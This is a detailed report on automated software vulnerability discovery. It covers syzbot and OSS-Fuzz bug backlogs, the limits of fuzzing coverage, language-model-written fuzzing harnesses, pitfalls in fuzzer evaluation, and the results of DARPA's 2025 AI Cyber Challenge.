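- In January 2024, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024), in *SyzRetrospector*, reported that 4,604 of 5,570 bugs had patches, which leaves 966 without one.
- In November 2025 there were over 1,500 open bugs and over 6,500 fixed ones, according to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025).

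The number of open reports thus roughly tripled in six years, even though developers fixed thousands of bugs. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) reports that developers had fixed more than 7,000 bugs in total by April 2026.

The number of open reports is only a rough measure of unfixed flaws. It is too high because many old reports describe bugs that have already been fixed. In a 2022 message, Biggers cites a three-year-old report that was still open after its fix, and explains that closing such reports is slow because someone must first work out the cause of each bug. But the number also leaves out reports that syzbot closed automatically because they were old and had no reproducer. In *syzbot ci*, Nogikh (2025) counts more than 13,500 reports since 2017, while only about 8,000 bugs were listed as fixed or open. The rest presumably include duplicates and invalid reports as well as those syzbot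 closed. The Linux Plumbers Conference summary *Syzbot* (2023) shows a similar gap, with more than 10,000 published findings and more than 5,500 addressed.

Fixes also take longer than in OSS-Fuzz. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. The median fix took 35 days, but the mean was 138 days because 13% took more than a year. Bugs from 2017 and 2018 raise these figures, since syzbot was then working through old flaws. From 2019 on, the yearly median stayed between 15 and 25 days, although discovery kept getting faster.

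For 3,371 of these bugs, Bai and colleagues could divide up the wait:

| Part of the wait | Average share |
|---|---|
| From the first crash to the first proposed patch | 51% |
| Revising the patch | 4% |
| Other review, until a maintainer accepts it | 11% |
| From acceptance to syzbot's confirmation that the crash is gone | 35% |

So half the delay comes before anyone has proposed a fix. The fixes are usually small, with a median of five changed lines in one file. This suggests that most of the effort goes into working out what is wrong, though the timestamps don't show whether a bug was hard or nobody had time to read it.

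Part of the difference between the two services may come from who asked for the reports. Developers join OSS-Fuzz by writing harnesses for their project, so they have already chosen to receive bug reports. Syzbot sends reports to kernel developers whether or not they asked, and Nogikh's 2023 talk lists requests not to fuzz certain parts of the kernel among its "controversial topics". Kernel bugs are also harder to fix. Bai and colleagues point out that many depend on the exact timing of several processors, or on rules about the code that nobody has written in a form a machine can check.

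Developers are more likely to address reports that contain more information. In Nogikh's data from 2020 to 2023, they addressed within 45 days 14% of reports without a reproducer, 19% of those with one, and 39% of those where syzbot had also identified the code change that caused the crash. They also fix newer bugs more often. In 2025, developers fixed 52% of the bugs that syzbot reported within a week of their introduction and 24% of those more than a year old. These are correlations, and a bug that is easy to trace automatically is probably also easier for a person to fix. Still, they suggest that a fuzzer could get more bugs fixed by producing better reports, even without finding more bugs.

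Syzbot's team has started to act on the second pattern by fuzzing proposed changes before maintainers accept them, which produced 105 findings between August and early December 2025. When a bug is found at this stage, the author is still working on the code, and maintainers don't have to track the bug down later.

The shortage of labour is partly due to a lack of funding. Biggers wrote in 2022 that syzbot had relied for five years on the assumption that people would handle every report properly, and that "unfortunately it isn't working" because nobody was funding the work. Some developers also question whether every bug deserves a fix. In a July 2026 exchange on the kernel mailing list, *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, one developer rejected the goal of zero syzbot reports because their managers wouldn't support it and they didn't have enough free time to pursue it. A large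 backlog can therefore reflect reasonable priorities, but somebody still has to spend time triaging the reports to know which ones are safe to ignore.

### What the fuzzers miss

Continuous fuzzing can test a shrinking share of a project's code as the project grows. Shirai and colleagues give the example of mbedtls, an encryption library. Over 2,247 coverage reports, the library grew steadily while the number of lines the fuzzers ran stayed almost constant.

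Mbedtls is an extreme case, but coverage levels off in many projects. Across all 878 projects, the median share of lines covered rises almost without interruption as sessions accumulate (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is an unbroken rise). Within a typical project, the correlation is practically zero (0.006). One likely reason is that fewer projects have long histories, so the later medians describe a different group of projects from the earlier ones. The figures for individual projects are a better guide to what a maintainer can expect from leaving the fuzzer on. Coverage doesn't reliably predict how many bugs a fuzzer will find, but a fuzzer can't trigger a crash in code it never runs.

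More computing time does little to overcome most of these plateaus. In a study that Shirai and colleagues cite, the design of the harness caused 61.7% of the obstacles that stopped fuzzers from reaching new code. Slow repair can also reduce discovery, because a fuzzer rarely gets past a bug that crashes the program early on most inputs. Ding and Le Goues found that 11% of the bugs ClusterFuzz checked for this problem were blockers. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, three times as long as for other bugs.

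A harness can also run for years without testing what it was meant to test. In 2026 the FuzzingBrain project checked existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses for mistakes. After it repaired a broken harness for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the fuzzer exposed a 25-year-old memory error. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* rates this flaw as low severity. The project's 62 reported vulnerabilities, most of which came from such checks, include more serious ones, such as a high-severity failure in RapidJSON, a library for reading data files. A dashboard showing that a project is continuously fuzzed is therefore weak evidence that its code has no serious flaws.

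Fuzzing also misses parts of the kernel. Most kernel code is drivers, which control devices such as cameras and network cards, and some drivers cannot be tested without the device. Even in code that syzbot does reach, bugs can go unfound for a long time. Bursey and colleagues put the average time to find a bug at more than 405 days. In Nogikh's 2025 figures, the median is 51 days, and a quarter of the bugs took 291 days or more. The mean is far above the median because a minority of bugs stay hidden for years.

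Fuzzers also miss some kinds of flaw altogether. A flaw that lets the wrong person log in, for instance, may never cause a crash. Keller and colleagues looked at 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs in projects that also had entries in the CVE list. Only 9.2% were of the same type as a published vulnerability in the same project. They conclude that projects should not rely on fuzzing as their main protection.

### Harnesses written by language models

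Writing a harness takes knowledge of both the fuzzer and the project, so it suits a system that can read code. In 2023 Google began using language models to write and improve harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. Later versions automatically gave the model more information about the project, which made it less likely to invent functions or other details.

About a year and a half into this work, Google had extended fuzzing coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by more than 370,000 lines of code, SC Media reported. The average was about 1,360 lines per project. The new harnesses had led to 26 vulnerabilities that Google said the fuzzers could not have found without them. Kilian and Ingram list OpenSSL among the programs where the new harnesses exposed flaws.

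Comparing the 26 vulnerabilities with the more than 10,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to find by 2023 understates the method, because these projects had been fuzzed before and most of the easy bugs were already gone. The earlier harnesses had been the limiting factor, since the same kind of fuzzer found the vulnerabilities once it could reach the code.

The models have not taken over preparation. In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram still listed maintaining harnesses among the burdens on open-source developers. Generating more harnesses can also add work, because each working harness can lead to new reports, and most of the people who must handle those reports are the ones who had too little time to write harnesses.

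### The division of labour after ten years

In 2016, OSS-Fuzz found the FreeType error, proved it and checked the fix without human help. Those are still the stages that run most reliably without people. Automation has taken over parts of several other stages, but people still do some of the work in each.

| Stage | What machines do by 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Little | Decide which projects and which parts of the kernel to fuzz |
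| Prepare it | Rebuild the code; write some harnesses | Write and repair most harnesses, build files and system-call descriptions |
| Find | Run the search | Clear bugs that block it |
| Prove | Save the crashing input and shrink it | Investigate crashes that do not repeat |
| Triage | Remove duplicates; often identify the change that caused the bug | Work out the cause and decide whether it matters |
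| Patch | Draft some fixes | Write most fixes and approve the drafts |
| Check the patch | Rerun the crashing input | Judge whether the cause is gone |
| Deploy | Suggest fixes that older versions lack | Release and install the new version |

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug, so checking that the crash is gone doesn't prove the patch is correct. At least 4.1% of the kernel fixes that Bai and colleagues studied repaired an earlier fix from the same set.

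Some kernel fixes also don't reach older versions that are still supported. In October 2023, 421 syzbot reports were open for Linux 5.15, a version with long-term support. For 96 of them, the bug no longer occurred in the newest kernel, so developers had probably fixed it there without copying the fix back to 5.15. Syzbot can search for such missing fixes, and 47 of the 64 it proposed for two long-term versions were correct.

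The division of labour is changing fastest in patching. In July 2026 Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for a bug's cause and writes a fix. The system tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and keeps the program's features working. It covers only memory errors in C and C++ projects, and during the trial phase Google's engineers review each patch before a maintainer sees it. Kilian and Ingram attribute this caution to the large volumes of AI-generated patches that maintainers already receive, many of which take more time to review than they save.

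*Syzbot BoF (2025)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) describes similar plans by syzbot's team, which made high precision a condition for the trial. The team has since deployed AI agents that draft patches and assess reports, as described in *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server*. Reviewers comment on each draft in ordinary language, and the agent answers questions and revises it. A person has to sign the patch before it goes to the public mailing lists. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) reports that kernel maintainers had merged nine of these patches and approved four more by early August 2026. For comparison, syzbot reports about 1,500 new findings a year.

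## How fuzzing researchers found their own measurements unreliable

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot mostly run established fuzzers, but researchers keep inventing new ones. To publish a new fuzzer, they usually have to show that it outperforms an older one. They can compare the two by running both on the same programs and counting the bugs each finds. Several groups have checked how their field makes these comparisons and found that routine choices, such as how long to run the fuzzers, can change which one performs better.

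### How small choices change the winner

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, surveyed 32 papers published from 2012 to 2018 and found problems in every evaluation:

- In 17 papers, the researchers did not report how many times they ran each fuzzer, which probably means once. Fuzzers make random choices, so a second run could have given a very different result.
- In the other 15, nobody used a statistical test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.
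- In 19 papers, the researchers gave few or no details about their starting inputs.
- Eleven papers include experiments that lasted about six hours or less.
- Only about a quarter of the papers count bugs directly. Most count crashing inputs and rely on a shortcut to remove duplicates.

To find out whether these problems mattered, Klees and colleagues spent more than 50,000 processor-hours comparing AFL, a popular fuzzer that 14 of the 32 papers used as their baseline, with AFLFast, a research version meant to improve on it. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time. The table shows how many crashes each found in nm, a program that lists the names used in compiled code.

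| Setting | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| Empty starting file, 24 hours, one selected run of each | just over 1,200 | about 800 |
| Empty starting file, 24 hours, median run | 448 | 1,239 |
| One small valid starting file, 24 hours, median run | 23 | 24 |
| Three sampled starting files, 6 hours, median run | 0 | 4 |
| Three sampled starting files, 24 hours, median run | 14 | 8 |

AFLFast easily outperformed AFL when both started from an empty file, although someone who ran each fuzzer only once could have concluded the opposite. With one small valid file, the two fuzzers tied. With three sampled files, AFLFast led after six hours and AFL led after 24, and both leads were statistically significant. The results also depended on the program being tested. AFLFast did better on nm and two related programs but had no significant advantage on the video tool FFmpeg or the image converter gif2png.

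These figures count crashes, and Klees and colleagues acknowledge that the swings might be smaller or larger in a count of real bugs. They made that count for one program, cxxfilt, which decodes C++ names. Their runs produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classed as unique because they took different routes through the code. The researchers tried every input on 812 versions of the program to see which code change stopped each crash. Nine fixes stopped all but about 100 of the crashes.

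That is more than 6,000 "unique" crashes per bug. Part of the excess comes from pooling many runs, since AFL removes duplicates only within a run. But a typical AFLFast run still produced about 1,400 crashes, and no run found more than eight of the nine bugs. Another common shortcut groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, and about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. A researcher who kept one crash per group could therefore have discarded the only evidence of a bug.

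The comparison also depended on whether researchers counted crashes or bugs. In cxxfilt, AFLFast found many more crashes than AFL (p = 10^-10) but only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

### What changed after 2018

*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the field had taken this advice. It identified 289 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and studied a random 150 in detail. Some habits had improved. Of the 150 papers, 56% included at least one 24-hour experiment and 71% compared fuzzers by the bugs found. Statistical practice had improved less. No statistical test appeared in 63% of the papers and no measure of uncertainty in 73%, while 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs.

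Some of the statistical tests that researchers did use could not have found a significant difference. The usual one, the Mann-Whitney test, uses only the order of the results. With three runs of each fuzzer, there are 20 ways to order the results by fuzzer, and in two of them all of one fuzzer's results rank above all of the other's. Even a perfect separation therefore has a 10% probability of arising by chance, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. With four runs each, that probability falls to 2.9% (2 in 70), but any overlap between the results can push it back above 5%. In 22 of the 150 papers, researchers used this test with five runs or fewer.

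Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers, but could not fully confirm the claims of any of them.

| Fuzzer | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| MemLock | It produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but found three bugs to AFL's four. |
| SoFi | Developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities it was said to have found in modern browser engines. |
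| DARWIN | It had the best coverage on 4 of 18 programs, compared with 15 of 19 in the paper. |
| FuzzJIT | It covered 2% to 12% less code than its main rival, compared with 16% to 33% more in the paper. |
| EcoFuzz | It led on an unusual measure, the number of "paths" found, but covered less code than its rivals in nearly every comparison. |
| PolyFuzz | Its published starting files covered 3.7 times as much code as its rival's. Its developers said they had used the same files for both. |
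| Firm-AFL | Missing settings and instructions meant that only part of one experiment would run. |
| FishFuzz | Its coverage lead on one program fell from 8.4% to 1.7% under a neutral measurement. |

DARWIN uses an evolutionary method to decide how to alter inputs. When Schloegel and colleagues checked DARWIN, they replaced that method with random choices and found no significant difference in performance. DARWIN still ranked above AFL overall, but the evolutionary method may have contributed little to that result.

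The researchers chose these eight papers because something in each evaluation had already caught their attention, so the sample shows how comparisons go wrong but not how often. Published code was a weak guarantee of a sound evaluation. Five of the eight papers had earned badges from independent reviewers, but those badges certify at most that other people can obtain and use the code.

Many researchers also count entries in the CVE list as evidence that a new fuzzer matters in practice. Schloegel and colleagues traced 339 entries claimed in 35 papers. Developers had acknowledged or fixed 43% of them. Another 26% were still sealed, so outsiders could not check them. Maintainers had ignored 20%, and 11% were invalid. Some of the ignored reports may describe real bugs, but at least 14 concerned projects that were long abandoned or hardly used. Ding and Le Goues found that the CVE list leaves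 out nearly all OSS-Fuzz bugs. A count of entries can therefore be far too low for one tool and too high for another.

### Coverage as a substitute for bugs

Bugs are rare, and an evaluator may find too few to compare two fuzzers. Coverage, the amount of code a fuzzer executes, can be measured in every run. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested how well coverage works as a substitute for bug counts. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, which took about 13 years of processor time. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers removed the remaining duplicates, leaving 235.

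Coverage and bugs found rose together as a run went on, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A high correlation is almost inevitable here because both totals can only grow. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by bugs, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50. This second figure compares fuzzers with one another, which is the purpose of a benchmark. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which describes another platform for comparing fuzzers, reports correlations between coverage and distinct bugs that are mostly below 0.60.

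Even where two fuzzers differed significantly on both coverage and bug counts, the two measures gave different winners on about 11% of programs. With a much stricter standard of evidence on both measures (p ≤ 0.0001), this fell to 4%, but only 11 of the 45 pairs of fuzzers met that standard often enough to count. When only the coverage difference had to meet it, the winners differed on 18% of programs. The 18% figure is the relevant one for an evaluator who measures coverage alone, because they can apply the stricter standard only to coverage.

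One reason is that running a faulty line often doesn't trigger the flaw. In the library's membership program, a fuzzer that tries only short names always runs the line that copies the name but never causes a crash.

Noise in the bug counts may also explain some of the disagreement. Böhme and colleagues found that two rounds of coverage measurements ranked the fuzzers almost identically, but they report no such check for bugs, and they had only about ten bugs per program. The 0.50 therefore shows that the two measures are not interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that coverage is worse. Böhme and colleagues recommend reporting both.

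### Planted bugs and real ones

Planting bugs in a program gives an evaluator a list of bugs that a fuzzer should find. LAVA, a tool published in 2016, inserts them into existing programs automatically. Its test set, LAVA-M, has four small programs, one of which contains more than 2,000 planted bugs. Each bug produces a telltale sign when an input triggers it, so an evaluator can count exactly how many the fuzzer found.

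LAVA's bugs follow a simple pattern, and Klees and colleagues cite experiments in which fairly simple techniques found all the bugs in LAVA-M. A fuzzer can get a perfect score by being good at that pattern, so the score is weak evidence of how well it will find programmers' mistakes. In 2018 Klees and colleagues still listed LAVA-M among the acceptable choices. By 2024 researchers generally considered it flawed, according to Schloegel and colleagues, although 17% of the papers in their sample had used it.

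Other test sets use real programs or real bugs, and each gives the evaluator a different kind of right answer.

| Test set | What it contains | What the evaluator knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA-M | Four programs with automatically planted bugs | Which planted bug each input triggers | The bugs are artificial and easy to reach |
| Cyber Grand Challenge programs | Small programs written around planted flaws | Which flaws the organisers planted | The programs average only 1,774 lines |
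| Magma | Real bugs from the past, put back into newer versions of the programs | Which known bug each input triggers | It contains only bugs that somebody has already found |
| FuzzBench | Real programs, many taken from OSS-Fuzz | How much code each fuzzer runs | There is no complete list of bugs |

Real bugs like Magma's avoid LAVA's artificial pattern, but Böhme and colleagues list several ways they can still mislead. A test set built from past discoveries favours the fuzzers that made them and doesn't count any new bugs a fuzzer finds. If curators put several old bugs into one version of a program, one bug can hide another. Curators also sometimes add a check that reports when an input has triggered a bug, and that check depends on their idea of what triggers the bug.

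*FIXREVERTER* (2022) describes a tool that plants bugs by finding code that matches the pattern of a typical bug fix and undoing it. The planted bugs therefore resemble mistakes that programmers have made and corrected.

Böhme and colleagues ran the fuzzers first and identified the bugs afterwards, instead of starting from a fixed list. This is fairer to a tool that finds something unexpected, but it takes a lot of resources. Although they chose program versions with unusually many known bugs, no fuzzer found any bugs in 7 of the 24 programs.

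Even when a benchmark uses real programs, the choice of programs can affect how fuzzers rank. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff et al., 2022) found that AFL would rank higher if a benchmark contained larger programs, or starting inputs that already covered more code. A fuzzer's rank therefore depends partly on the benchmark's programs and starting inputs.

### The rising cost of each new bug

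The amount of computing also affects the result, but very differently for old and new bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. They conclude that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

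They illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which Google has stopped finding new bugs with 25,000 machines running for a month. It switches to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. At that rate, each new bug takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before, since 2.5^5 is about 100.

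If a random input triggers a particular bug with probability p, then n inputs find that bug with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of bugs found is the sum of these probabilities over all the bugs. If each bug is half as likely to be triggered as the one before, doubling the number of inputs finds roughly one more bug, so finding ten more takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many inputs. Running 1,024 times as many inputs in the same time would also find the first bug again 1,024 times faster.

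The result depends on several assumptions:

- The fuzzer stays the same and searches at random.
- The machines share every useful input at once and at no cost. Real machines do worse. In a trial with up to 32 machines, fuzzers that did not share inputs scaled little better than fuzzers that ignored coverage.
- A few bugs are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely rare. If only one bug were left, or if all bugs were equally likely, the exponential cost would disappear.

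Böhme and Falk also simulated the larger numbers of machines in their main experiments by dividing the times from ordinary runs, so a bug found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight. This method guarantees that adding machines speeds up the rediscovery of known bugs. But the exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find new bugs is a real finding, because it depends on how slowly new bugs appeared as the runs went on.

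The finding about how much computing fuzzing needs does not directly apply to systems that reason about code, because it describes giving more computing to the same random search. A system that can read code changes the probability of finding a flaw, much as symbolic execution does for flaws that need one exact value. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for their reactions, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann similarly replied that better ways of altering inputs could reduce the computing needed "by orders of magnitude". Google's model-written harnesses, for example, allowed the same kind of fuzzer to reach new flaws.

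The same arithmetic could still apply to repeated runs of one language model. It holds however the model searches, provided each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of finding each flaw. Runs will then keep finding the same easy flaws, while the remaining hard ones take more and more attempts to find. How quickly the number of attempts grows depends on how the chances vary across flaws, which cannot be determined for a language model from fuzzer data. An agent that keeps notes and avoids repeating its own work might do better than independent attempts would.

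AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each new AI model makes some previously undiscoverable flaws discoverable and exposes a further set of harder ones. AISLE is an AI security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. A better system would start a new curve, on which each further bug could again cost more to find than the last.

### A checklist for evaluating automated discovery

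Klees et al., Böhme et al. and Schloegel et al. give overlapping advice, most of which applies to any system that searches for flaws, including one built on a language model.

1. Compare the system with the version it was built from, with the latest versions of its strongest rivals, and with a copy that lacks the new idea. In a contest with points, include a do-nothing baseline.
2. Use at least ten programs of the kind that people rely on, and explain how they were chosen.
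3. Run each system at least ten times on each program, and preferably 20. Böhme and colleagues found little benefit beyond 20, but a small difference between two systems may need more.
4. Run fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plot the results over time. For a language model, the equivalent is to report results at several token budgets.
5. Give every system the same computing power and starting material, and count any time spent on preparation. Report human work such as tuning as well, which Schloegel and colleagues warn can favour one system without appearing in the figures.
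6. Count distinct bugs, ideally by the fix that removes each one, and report coverage as a second measure.
7. State whether the bugs are planted, historical or new. Planted bugs alone are weak evidence about real software.
8. Keep some programs back during development, so that nobody can tune the system to the test.
9. Report a statistical test, the size of the difference and the spread between runs.
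10. Ask maintainers whether new findings are real, and do not use the number of CVE entries as a score.
11. Publish the code, exact versions, starting inputs and raw results, so that other people can repeat the comparison.

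## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025

Seven years after the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA began a second tournament for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. It used real open-source projects instead of the tiny programs custom-built for the 2016 contest, and it gave every finalist a budget for commercial language models. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Of 42 entrants, seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Two of the finalists, Shellphish and Trail of Bits, had also competed in the earlier contest.

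Zhang and colleagues wrote the most detailed study of the final. The group has members from three finalist teams, including the winner, and from Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. They studied the code of all seven systems and the full competition database, and questioned every team.

### The final

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each system received 48 scored challenges built from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged from libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 synthetic vulnerabilities in these projects. Some challenges had no planted vulnerability and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

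The challenges imitated events in ordinary software development. In 16 full scans, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, as a developer might before a release. In 32 delta scans, it received a proposed code change and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. Up to eight challenges ran at once. The organisers also sent out 13 reports of suspected flaws, in the format that code-scanning tools use. The systems had to judge whether each report was true, and five were false.

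Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their own systems when the final round opened. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and to fetch what they needed to build the software. Kim and colleagues report that the teams had rehearsed in three unscored rounds, which grew from two challenges in April to 30 in June.

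All seven systems combined fuzzing with language models, in very different proportions. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran several fuzzers, symbolic execution and language-model agents side by side, and used eight different agents to write patches. Trail of Bits split the work into small fixed steps so that cheaper models could do them. The security company Theori left most decisions to the models. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used models to write starting inputs.

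### How the scoring worked

A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | What it had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Crash the program reliably through one of the supplied harnesses | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Fix at least one flaw and pass the project's tests | 3 to 6 |
| Report check | Correctly judge one of the organisers' reports true or false | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Correctly link submissions that concern the same flaw | Up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 if a link was wrong |

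Points for proofs, patches and report checks fell steadily from the maximum to half of it as time ran out. A bundle that linked a proof to its patch earned half of their combined points, and up to three more if it also included the matching report. A system that instantly proved, patched and linked a flaw would therefore earn 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle, or 12 in total.

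An accuracy multiplier then reduced the total for each challenge:

challenge score = (1 − (1 − r)^4) × (proofs + patches + report checks + bundles)

Here r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system proves a flaw with half the time left (1.5 points), patches it with a quarter left (3.75) and links the two (2.625), for a total of 7.875. If it also submits three patches that don't work, r falls to 50% and it loses about half a point, or 6%. With nine bad patches instead of three, r falls to 25% and it loses about 2.5 points. The penalty was mild until most submissions were wrong. A 6% deduction probably understates how much a maintainer would mind receiving one false report for every true one.

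The rules for patches were stricter than in the 2016 final, when only competitors' attacks tested them. A patch now counted as a fix only if it stopped every proof of the flaw from any team or from the organisers. This meant one team's proof could invalidate another team's patch, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out before the results came in. People also reviewed the patches afterwards. A team could submit a patch without having proved the flaw itself. The semifinal had not allowed this, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching than at finding flaws.

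An idle system would have scored zero, so these scores don't need the separate do-nothing baseline that the 2016 scores do.

### What the systems found and fixed

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The table shows each team's points after the accuracy penalty and its combined spending on computing and models.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Report checks | Bundles | Total | Spending |
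|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
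| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Published percentages differ because the organisers changed the total. At the award ceremony in August 2025 they counted 70 known flaws, so Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives 77% found and 61% patched. They later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

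The number of real flaws also changed. DARPA announced 18 flaws, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. According to OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, the firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues after the contest. Reviewers were still working through the submissions when DARPA made its announcement, which probably explains most of the increase. Finding these flaws is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted ones, because they arose in ordinary development and Google's OSS-Fuzz was already testing many of the projects.

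#### The 2024 semifinal

The semifinal used 59 planted flaws in five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems together found 22 of the flaws (37%), patched 15 (25%), and also found one real bug in SQLite. By the final, the average time to produce a patch had fallen from two hours to 45 minutes.

Part of this improvement must be real, but the two events differ too much to measure how much. The final had different projects and flaws, larger budgets, and a standard set-up borrowed from OSS-Fuzz, whereas in the semifinal each team had to do a lot of engineering to support each project. In *aixcc recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, thinks that neither the team's system nor the competition's infrastructure was mature enough in 2024. Most of the change was in finding flaws, as the share of found flaws that the systems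 patched rose only from 68% to 80%.

#### What "$152 per task" covers

DARPA's announcement put the average cost per competition task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines the figure more narrowly, as the cost of one successful proof, patch, report check or bundle. Finding and fixing a flaw takes several of these successes, so $152 is not the full cost of doing both.

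The average of $152 per success probably includes duplicates, so it may not be the cost of a useful success. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies some 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Spending per repaired flaw is more informative. Trail of Bits (2025) reports 19 successful patches, which works out at about $2,100 each, including the cost of the search. That may still be cheap compared with expert labour, but the figure leaves out two years of development, the preparation of the challenges and the human review of the patches.

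### Why stability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between the teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept working for the whole round. They divide the final into seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, scored in all seven. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse was largely inactive after the early phases.

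The likely causes were ordinary engineering problems. One Wireshark challenge had 47 harnesses that each took up about 21 gigabytes once built, so a system needed about a terabyte of disk space for them. This probably triggered the failures at Trail of Bits and Theori. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The systems that kept running had faults too. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code, and Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly. Even Atlantis silently did nothing on the challenges from poi, a Java library for office documents, although these contained seven of the 63 flaws.

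Many of the flaws that the stalled systems missed were easy to find. The organisers had put simple flaws in Wireshark and two other projects to test patching and duplicate recognition. All of these flaws came in the third phase or later, so finding them depended mostly on whether a system was running at that point.

The timing of the failures is well documented, but their causes are less certain. The teams uploaded only selected logs, and Zhang and colleagues describe their explanations as the most likely hypotheses. They also don't calculate what each team would have scored without its outage. The winning team, whose system's main strength was stability, wrote much of the study. Still, the scores over time come from the organisers' database, and lack of skill doesn't easily explain why a strong system would suddenly stop scoring. Team Atlanta recalls feeling more relief than excitement at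 winning, because the contest had demanded "extreme engineering reliability".

High spending went with high scores, but this is weak evidence that money bought points. A system that has stopped working also stops spending.

Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of the accuracy penalty. Before the penalty, Theori led by about 227 points to 220. Only 32% of its patch submissions counted as accurate, mostly because of bursts of bad patches on a few challenges. The penalty took away 16.3 points, and losing second place reduced Theori's prize by $1.5 million.

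### Single techniques in the laboratory

A low score could mean that a system lacked skill or that it had crashed. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary techniques one at a time on every planted flaw, under good conditions.

Parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer share useful inputs, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in at least one of three runs. Each run spent up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw. The method found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java programs accept only inputs with a strict structure, which random changes tend to break.

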